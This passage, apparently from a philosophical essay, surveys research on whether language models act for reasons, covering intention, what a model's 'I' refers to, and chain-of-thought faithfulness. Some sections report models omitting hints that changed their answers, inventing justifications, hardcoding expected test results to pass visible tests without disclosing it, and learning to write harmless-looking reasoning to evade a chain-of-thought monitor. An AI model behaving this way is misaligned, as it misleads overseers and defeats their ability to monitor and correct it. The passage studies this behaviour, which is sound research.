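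A model might also have learned the rules of assertion without applying them to speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models largely judged such sentences odd, but accepted them far more often when the imaginary speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, so they were not responding only to the words. For models with reasoning switched on, reading aloud raised acceptance by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

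But the models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked what a speaker in a given state of mind could say and, separately, what state of mind someone who said it could be in. In their written reasoning, the models often named the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This fits Muhammad's finding, although judging Robin's sentences is different from being committed to one's own.

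### Representations and goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish whether models represent the world from whether they are disposed to act in stable ways. They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one study they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could then read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered this activity to flip a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

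The model's next move depends on the activity whether or not anyone is looking. This counts against an objection Keshet could make, that the activity has a meaning only for the researchers who interpret it. The assistant might similarly have an internal state that stands for the 11:40 arrival and affects which ticket it buys.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have goals. Their best new evidence for goals comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the bug is in a certain file. But its goal comes from a user's prompt, it usually remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and small changes in wording can make it behave differently.

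The first two points do not seem to rule out practical reasoning. Employees often get their goals from someone else. A person with severe amnesia can still fill the kettle because she wants tea, since she only has to remember what she is doing until she has done it.

Instability is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If the assistant would have booked a different train had the woman written "Fri" instead of "Friday", something other than the timetable affected its choice. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, one wanting to win at chess and another to write poetry. This could explain why a model pursues different goals in different sessions, but not why it would choose different trains for the same goal. They also suggest that a stable goal, such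 as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varied behaviour, but that would not explain why "Fri" and "Friday" lead to different trains either.

### Is weak responsiveness to reasons enough?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, requires less than Keshet does. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she says that an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The agent need not always do what is best. She adds that free agency requires more, including beliefs and intentions that persist over time.

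Sekatskaya thinks current models arguably meet this standard. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel has no fixed rule for deciding how much of the truth to tell. Sekatskaya argues that models have to weigh considerations in much the same way.

Keshet agrees that free will depends on responding to reasons, not on randomness, but denies that models respond to reasons. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what it takes to recognise a reason. A thermostat would switch the heating off if the room were warmer, but it doesn't recognise warmth as a reason to do so.

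According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers set a demanding standard for reasoning, such as Boghossian's taking condition, and think only something with beliefs or intentions can reason. Models cannot meet this standard if they have no such attitudes. Others object that it would exclude animals and unconscious reasoning. Nicholas Shea instead distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents from procedures that work with any content. A model that writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may only have learned to associate those words. Similarly, an assistant might only have learned to write "9:15" after requests about Leeds, or it might be able to compare any arrival time with any deadline.

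There is some evidence that models can learn general procedures. One small model, trained on simple computer programs, learned to track the values of variables using a method that did not depend on which variables they were. Language models also seem to have a general mechanism for syllogisms, though their knowledge of the world can override it. People make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

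A general procedure is not quite enough for recognising reasons either, since a thermostat can compare any temperature with any setting. The thermostat responds only to those two things, whereas the assistant can also take account of a strike or the woman's bad knee. Recognising reasons is a matter of degree, and today's assistants can do it much more fully than a thermostat. But an agent that can respond to good reasons may still act on something else, so we would have to test whether the assistant made this booking because of the arrival time.

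### Defining intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define what an agent intends to cause. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

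In simplified symbols, let π be the agent's actual policy, meaning its way of choosing what to do, and let π′ be an alternative. *U* is how good the result is for the agent, and E is the average the agent expects, given its beliefs. The agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if, for some alternative π′,

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true.

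Suppose growth is worth 5 to Alice and watering itself is worth -1. Watering then gives her 4, and not watering gives her 0. If growth were guaranteed, not watering would give her 5, which is more than 4, so she intends growth. Watering also wets the path, which she doesn't care about. If only the wet path were guaranteed, not watering would still give her 0, so she doesn't intend to wet the path. Guaranteeing both would also satisfy the inequality, but guaranteeing growth is enough by itself, so the wet path isn't counted among the outcomes she intends.

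The full definition also limits intentions to circumstances in which the agent's choice matters. A video app's algorithm may intend to keep a viewer watching, but not when she has fallen asleep and the app would keep playing regardless of what the algorithm chose.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that an observer can test by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when doing so makes it strictly better off. They say it is unclear how far language models meet such assumptions.

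The definition identifies an agent's ends, including steps towards a further end, but not the considerations it reasoned from. It also has trouble with the case of Peter, who valued both the army's pay and serving his country but enlisted only for the pay. If each is worth 5 to him and enlisting in itself is worth −3, enlisting gives him 7. Staying at home would give him 5 if only the pay were guaranteed and 10 if both were. He would therefore stay at home only if both were guaranteed, so the definition counts both as intended. We could give serving his country a value of 0 because it did not move him, but then we would need to know his reason before applying the definition.

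The definition also leaves out the first person. An observer who knows what Alice believes and values can apply it without asking her anything, and the result is the same whether or not she knows why she is watering. It assumes that an agent knows which decisions are its own, though Ward and colleagues do allow for mistakes about other people. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not realising that the pedestrian is his uncle.

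But people can also fail to recognise themselves. The philosopher John Perry described a shopper who knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess, but not that he is that person. The inequality does not represent the shopper's discovery that he is the one making the mess. On Small's view this matters for practical reasoning, because an agent needs to think "I can do this by doing that".

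### Who is "I"?

When the assistant writes "I'll book that one", it is not obvious what "I" refers to. *Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper on how to count minds in language models, considers several candidates. One is the process running through a single conversation. Another is the part of that process in which one character, or persona, is active. A third is the machinery in the trained network that produces this persona wherever it appears. If a conversation drifts from the usual assistant to another persona, the second and third views imply that one mind has replaced another, and the new mind need not share the old one's premises.

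A persona can also seem more continuous than the system that produces it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that software may rebuild the persona for each conversation from stored logs, instructions and user profiles. Developers can also influence what a model identifies with. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, the current instance or the whole model family. A model's statement about what it is may therefore reflect the account its developers trained it on.

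Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where such statements come from in two families of small models whose developers had published the intermediate stages of training. She presented ten statements about inner life in five ways:

- a direct question to the model
- a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question
- a quoted statement, with a question about what produced it
- a third-person report that someone had asked the model
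- a direct question after telling the model that it has no inner life

Before its assistant training, a model called OLMo 2 mostly wrote about AI in the third person. In 74% of the 765 passages where it wrote as an AI in the first person, it was continuing a story. By the end of its initial training, it produced about 6 passages with first-person statements by an AI for every 100 with third-person references to one. After assistant training, it produced 195 for every 100.

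The wording came largely from a small set of example conversations. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion words or word fragments in a proxy for OLMo 2's initial training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the examples.

The finished model's statements still depended heavily on how the question was put:

| How Šekrst put the question | Denials before assistant training | Denials after assistant training |
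|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Direct question after saying it has no inner life | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Question about a quoted statement | 10.4% | 2.4% |

The low figure for quotations is unsurprising, because that question is about a sentence, not the model. The first two rows make a fairer comparison, because the model was asked the same question in both. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished model wrote as an AI in the first person in 5.2% of passages, down from 33.8%.

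She concludes that these models' denials of consciousness are no better evidence about their inner states than their claims to be conscious. That seems right for the models she tested, but the largest had only 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and she did not ask them about their reasons for acting.

One might think of the assistant as a role that the network plays. Šekrst compares it with an actor who says she is Danish in the third act of *Hamlet* but would deny it offstage. An actor has ends of her own, such as giving a good performance, which explain why she speaks her lines. Šekrst thinks a language model has no offstage. If so, the model has no separate ends that explain what the assistant does, and any premises for the booking would belong to the system as it behaves in that role.

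A model's "I" may also refer more clearly when the model acts than when it describes its inner life. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the finished OLMo 2 described a human day, such as a walk by a river, in 24 out of 25 attempts. An assistant that offers to walk to the station and ask about the train uses "I" in much the same way. But if it offers to book a ticket only when it has access to the booking site, and says it can't when it loses access, its "I can" changes with what this system can do. That is much of what Small's account requires, even if the assistant has no settled view about whether it is a network or a persona.

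### When an instruction is a premise

Everything in a prompt can affect what a model writes, but not all of it works as a premise. Sekatskaya observes that a lift is safe because of how engineers built it, whereas a language model has to read and interpret its safety instructions. An instruction can therefore do more than a physical part, but it may still only cause the model's output without serving as a premise.

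Instructions can also give a model an end. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model first hinted at monkeys, and once the user had said "monkey", it began hinting at bananas. The added sentence gave the model a premise about how to achieve its end.

In some of Šekrst's results, what influenced the model's answer looks more like a mere cause than a premise. When she asked the finished model whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 attempts. When she asked for a single word with no hedging, it said no in 15 and yes in 9. A request for a short answer is no reason to choose yes over no, so the request changed some of the answers without supporting them.

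When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said in 19 of 25 attempts that it was conscious. This instruction is no evidence of consciousness either, so it could not properly be a premise for *believing* that the model is conscious. But it could be a premise for *saying* so if the model took it as a request to play along, just as a child's request to play a game gives someone a reason to say "I'm the king" but no reason to believe it.

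If the assistant's end is to do what the woman wants, her wish to arrive before noon is one of its premises, much as the other woman's wish was a premise for Anscombe's messenger. Suppose she now writes that her meeting has moved to three o'clock and that she would like to save money. If the assistant then looks for a cheaper, later train, it has treated the noon deadline as a reason for choosing the 9:15. An assistant that keeps the 9:15 may be following her earlier words without considering why they mattered.

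A tester can also separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from the effect of its wording. If the assistant books the same train however the user phrases her request, but a different one when she changes her deadline from noon to three, then its choice depends on the deadline rather than the phrasing.

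## Does a language model's written reasoning contain its premises?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical chain of thought. A user asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this working can help produce the answer. When the model gets to the perimeter, it can take the 13 from its own text. But it could also write the same working and get the answer from the question alone. It may have learned the perimeter of this very common triangle in training, in which case it would have answered 30 whatever it had written about the third side.

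### Two routes to an answer

A model can take both routes at once, through its written reasoning and straight from the prompt. Jia and colleagues, who drew this distinction, write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and hold that a faithful chain must meet three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who has only the chain. If four options still seem equally likely, H is 2 bits, and if only one is possible, H is 0.
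- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once we have the chain, the prompt gives us almost no further information about the answer, so there is no sign of a shortcut.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can be sufficient without being necessary. The triangle working is sufficient because anyone who reads it can tell that the answer is 30. But if the model only remembered the perimeter, the working was not necessary.

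Even a chain that meets all three may leave out something a reader wants to know. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might copy this into its last step without mentioning the source, then take its answer of 32 from that step. The answer would then depend on the chain, and the chain would contain the model's premise that the three sides add up to 32 cm. But the reader would think that the model had added badly, when in fact it had copied the total from the prompt. Similarly, Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia correctly reported that she chose the brightest stockings but did not know why they looked brightest to her.

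### The first tests

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that something a model never mentions can affect its answer. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and argued for it in detail without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks.

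The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that this experiment counts against the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. But Turpin and colleagues changed only the prompt and did not control what the model wrote.

Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself in the same year. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, then checked whether the answer changed. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the answer depended on the chain much more on some tasks than on others. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, within one company's family of models, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did.

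A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps will give the same answer when someone deletes its written reasoning, as a good mathematician would. Unchanged answers therefore don't show that the largest models were the least honest.

### How often do models mention a hint they used?

An option's position is no evidence that it is correct, but later experiments used hints that a sensible reasoner might rely on. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions.

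In March 2026, Young extended this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times with the five types of hint that added text to the prompt. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint.

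| What the hint told the model | Times it changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| In an earlier conversation, you chose this option | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

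The overall rate was 69.7%, but models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference. Models were most open about hints that involved cheating, and least open about hints that appealed to an expert or to their own past answers. Young had expected them to be most open about obvious hints.

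These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young also used a second method, which accepted any chain containing a phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of AI judges. Models acknowledged the professor 97.3% of the time by this method, compared with 53.9% by the first. It seems that they nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued for the answer as if the professor's opinion had not mattered.

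Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this may be because the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed since the earlier test.

Some of the switches may also have been coincidences. Young gave the models the hint about an earlier conversation 5,976 times, and the answer switched only 650 times. If adding any irrelevant sentence would have changed 6% of the answers, and a third of those changes would have landed on the hinted option, then about 120 of the 650 switches were coincidences, and the models were right not to mention the hint in those cases.

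Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised. That may be too strong, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question often gives no reasons.

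### Leaving out a premise and making one up

Suppose a model switches to option C because of the professor's opinion and then writes a paragraph about chemistry. It has left out a premise if it relied on that opinion without mentioning it, and it has made one up if it presents the chemistry as its reason but did not reason from it.

The model may have done only one of these. If the chemistry and the professor both persuaded it, everything in the paragraph could be an operative premise, and the paragraph would only be incomplete. But if the model would have chosen B without the professor, the paragraph leaves out the premise that matters most to a reader deciding how far to trust the answer.

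Barez and colleagues describe a clear case of invention found by Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. By tracing the model's internal activity, the researchers found that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from 4, although the derivation presented 0.8 as a ground for the answer.

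The model may still have used 0.8 after writing it. If the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and a tester changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3. The made-up value would then pass a test of necessity, which can show that a model used a step but not that the model had good grounds for it.

Hint experiments are better at detecting omissions, but they need careful interpretation because not every influence is a premise. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model can reason from it. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested probably didn't treat an option's position as evidence for it. If they didn't, they left out a cause of their answers but not a premise. They more likely invented reasons, since they argued in detail for options they had picked because of where those options appeared.

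Similar problems occur without planted hints. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without mentioning the change, so the 16 is in the chain but was not a premise of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts, though in a fairly low percentage of cases.

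### What happens when someone alters a step?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test written steps by changing one, deleting everything after it and letting the model carry on. One of their examples is about a woman who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The model correctly writes "Total = 5 + 3 = 8". The researchers change this step so that she buys 7 more and the total is 5 + 7 = 12. The model may then continue in three ways:

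- It writes that she has 8 apples, as if nobody had touched the step.
- It writes that the problem says 3, not 7, and corrects the total to 8.
- It writes that she now has 12 apples.

If the model answers 12, the altered step helped cause its answer. If it answers 8, it may still have relied on the original step, because it may have detected that the altered step conflicts with the problem and used the problem instead. The loan agent could likewise use the application instead of its altered notes.

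Jia and Mu made such changes for three models on school mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and a set of harder reasoning tasks. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly in at least three steps. For Google's Gemma-2-9B alone, this gave 21,238 altered chains. The table shows how often each model followed the altered step to a wrong answer:

| Task | Gemma's accuracy on the original questions | Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
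|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama relied more on the written steps in tasks that were harder for them. DeepSeek's model, whose training rewarded good reasoning, followed the altered step much less often outside school mathematics. It still fitted the pattern, because its accuracy was highest on general knowledge (52.4%), followed by school mathematics (38.5%) and harder reasoning (20.2%).

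The researchers had changed numbers in the mathematics problems but claims in the other tasks, so the kind of change might have explained the difference. To test this, they tried both kinds on easy and hard arithmetic. Changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of the easy problems and 64.5% of the hard ones, while inserting a false claim misled it in 6.5% and 18.6%. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the kind of change accounted for 0.8%.

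The general knowledge questions provide their best evidence, because they all had four options and the researchers altered them in the same ways. Gemma followed the altered step in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases, where it was usually right anyway, and in 53.7% of global facts cases.

The figures for the harder reasoning tasks are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the altered step in 24% of these tasks, compared with 44% according to the researchers' own labels. The 24% was still higher than the 15% they found for general knowledge and the 0% for school mathematics.

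It is much less clear how often a model noticed the change. Jia and Mu had an AI judge sort the continuations that reached the right answer into those that ignored the change and those that corrected it. The judge put the share that ignored it anywhere from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Whether a model noticed the change bears on whether it treats its steps as premises. A model that writes "the problem says 3, not 7" is checking a claim against its grounds, which is part of reasoning from a claim, but one that answers 8 without correcting the change may not be using its working at all.

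Jia and Mu think their results are a problem for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. On easy tasks the chain may have little to do with the answer, and on hard tasks the model may act on a bad step before anyone can intervene. The second problem seems less serious, because a monitor that checks the whole chain before letting the model act would still have time to catch the mistake.

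### Changing what the model represents instead of what it wrote

If editing a step in a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model may have used the original step, or it may just be responding to the edited text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by changing the model's internal activity while leaving the text unchanged.

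The researchers gave two small models from the Qwen3 family chains of made-up facts to follow. In a simplified example, the guardian of Blen is Grunkum, the guardian of Grunkum is Tavo, and the model has to name the guardian of Blen's guardian. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and then "Answer: Tavo". The researchers also run the model on a version in which Blen's guardian is Sorrel, whose own guardian is Pim. They record the model's internal activity as it writes "Sorrel", then substitute it for the activity at "Grunkum" in the original run. Step 1 still reads "Grunkum". If the model now answers "Pim", the content it represented at that step influenced the answer.

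This test is demanding because the answer has to change to one particular name. In the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to that name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activity in a random place. When they edited the text instead, the rate was 88.2%. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their written steps. On steps that went through both tests, the two rates differed by 11.4 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points for the shortest problems, which had two steps, and under 7 points for problems with six.

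Some of this difference may arise because the internal test missed steps that the model used. Even when the researchers replaced the activity for the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. The written steps had nearly as much effect as that ceiling allows.

In the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal change had the predicted effect less often as the problems got longer, falling from 68.4% of two-step problems to 29.7% of six-step ones. This may not conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that models rely on their steps more when a task is hard, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Jia and Mu counted wrong answers, whereas here the model had to finish the remaining lookups correctly and arrive at the predicted name. A weak model may use the altered step and then make a mistake in a later lookup. This study also varied the number of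 lookups, while Jia and Mu varied how likely the model was to get the question right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside models in a different way. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond roughly to recognisable concepts. They had five models answer questions from four datasets twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. They then found the features that were active at the answer both times, removed their contribution from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

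Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer without the shared features)

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability a good deal, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. An above-average overlap made an above-average effect only 8% more likely, so two lines of thought can involve the same concepts even when those concepts don't determine the answer.

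Some features that mattered to the answer also never appeared in the written reasoning. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features included one linked to academic terms and cultural heritage, and another linked to exam-style text. A model may well answer differently when a question looks like part of an exam, but the exam format is no reason to think that folk art needs protecting. So some of what the model left unwritten was probably never a premise.

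The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, and they measured its activity at the answer, not during the reasoning. Their results show that the model draws on shared concepts in both cases, but do not show whether it used any particular sentence it wrote.

### Can reasoning be informative without being complete?

Barez and colleagues conclude from studies like these that a chain of thought does not by itself explain a model's answer. They first argued this in July 2025, and in the November 2026 version they set out four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they should follow proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues treat the last condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and still report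 its reasoning accurately.

They also think chains are incomplete for a structural reason. A model computes many things in parallel but has to write one word after another. To find the square root of 144, it might remember that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for finding square roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. Its chain will usually describe only one of these. If someone deletes that step, the others may still produce the answer. When Lanham and colleagues removed "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain, the model still answered 12.

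This argument shows that a chain is likely to leave things out, but not that what it contains is false. If all three processes contributed, the multiplication fact was one of the model's grounds, just as the pay could have been one of Peter's reasons for enlisting even if he would have enlisted without it.

Barez and colleagues worry about how people use chains of thought. They had an AI model classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and it labelled 21.7% as relying on chains to explain how a model reached its answers. The share was 40% among papers on medical AI, but there were only 35 of these.

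Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have confused incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They first repeated the usual hint experiment with three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the chains leaving out a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the same chains, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those chains had affected the answers even though they did not mention the hint.

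The models may not have needed the content of those chains. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could first write meaningless dots, apparently because the extra text allowed more computation before the answer. Replacing a long chain with three dots removes both the content and the extra computation, so a changed answer doesn't show which the model needed.

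Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times. They reasoned that if a model omits a hint only because it is summarising, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b mentioned it at least once in close to 90% of cases, given 16 attempts in which the hint changed its answer. The other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option.

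The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions the professor in only one attempt out of ten will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). Someone who reads just one of that model's chains will usually find no mention of the hint. The result still shows that the model can put this influence into words, which makes it more plausible that the professor's opinion was one of its premises.

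A further experiment supports their case better. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentioned it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write more about the evidence for option C, and this evidence might then lead it to choose C. Such a chain would be a fair record of the model's later reasoning but would omit the hint that prompted it.

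The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and disagree mainly about whether a summary can leave out a hint that decided the answer and still count as faithful. Barez and colleagues don't ask a chain to describe every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. On omitted hints, ordinary standards seem to favour Barez and colleagues. We would not call a judge's written opinion faithful if it left out the phone call that changed the verdict, even if the judge sincerely believed every argument in it.

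But a chain can be useful without meeting that standard. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers should ask whether a chain contains enough information to monitor the model, not whether it contains everything. METR suggests treating the chain less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. A model that has to write down a complicated plan to carry it out can't easily leave the plan out of its chain, but it doesn't need to write down that it trusted a professor. This fits Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty, and it suggests that we can learn little from hint experiments with short questions about how much a model would reveal during a long and difficult task.

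Barez and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring. They also consider whether they are holding models to a higher standard than people, who rationalise too. They reply that people usually face cross-examination in important matters and have not been trained to hide their real reasons, and that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity but may not do the same to a person.

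### Training models to write down what they use

A model may learn to ignore its written reasoning because of mistakes in its training text. Wang and colleagues studied this by putting errors into the training examples for the small arithmetic models described earlier, which turn 2 × 9 − 19 into 18 − 19 and then into an answer. When few of the intermediate steps were wrong, the models learned to calculate the answer from the step they had written. Once errors passed a certain level, the models switched to calculating it from the original problem instead.

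That switch makes sense, because a step that is often wrong is a poor guide to the answer. It is more surprising that the models used their steps when the examples contained no errors, since both methods would then have worked perfectly. Wang and colleagues think the models settled on the simpler method, since computing 18 − 19 takes one operation and computing 2 × 9 − 19 takes two.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also lead it to rely on reasons that its written reasoning omits. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit hints through such training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding the reasoning directly is also risky. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor detected bad intentions in its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking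 reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Jia and colleagues therefore kept the rewards as they were and changed how the model learns from them. In their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the words of the chain of thought contribute directly to the training updates. This is meant to make the model better at writing reasoning it can use, rather than at jumping from the prompt to the answer.

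To see whether this worked, they measured how strongly the answer responded to a tiny change in each word. If *g*ₜ is the response to word *t*, the chain's share of the influence is

(sum of *g*ₜ over the words of the chain) ÷ (sum of *g*ₜ over all the words)

They first checked this measure on two existing models. AI judges had found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where it followed one, and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The chain's share of the influence was also higher for Qwen. A more obvious measure, how much the answer changed when the model could no longer see its chain, ranked the two models in the opposite order.

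In their first training experiment, a model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly copied the guess and seldom mentioned it. The new methods made it mention the guess far more often, but any chain containing the guessed number counted as a mention, even if the model didn't write that it was relying on the professor. The researchers also changed the number in the prompt and in the chain separately. The model's answers depended more on the number in the prompt after ordinary training, but at least as much on the number in the chain after training with CoT Gradient.

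In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty computer programs and earned a reward if the program passed a set of tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing programs that just listed the expected results. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed this trick in their reasoning, and instead discussed the bugs in general terms. They stated invented premises and left out the one they acted on. After training with CoT Gradient, the models cheated just as readily, but they usually wrote out the list of results in their reasoning, where a reader could see it.

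The third experiment tested whether the effect would carry over to a situation that was not in the model's training. Jia and colleagues trained a model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then gave it 1,000 new problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training did. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning included the hinted value about 90% of the time, while the model with ordinary training had become less likely to mention hints as its training went on.

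## Can a language model report why it made a choice?

When a model explains a choice it has already made, it could infer a likely reason by rereading the conversation, as anyone else could. To rule this out, researchers have asked models about their choices without showing them any of those choices.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two of OpenAI's 2024 models a set of random preferences. The researchers invented 100 agents, each of whom always faced the same kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each agent took whichever option had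 the higher weighted total.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices, 50 for each agent. The training examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers then had the models choose between new options on the agents' behalf, and worked out which weights best fitted the models' choices. The fitted weights correlated with the agents' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the agents' preferences.

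In fresh conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two condos and to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model gave no decision and had no earlier ones to look at. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that the trained models used in choosing:

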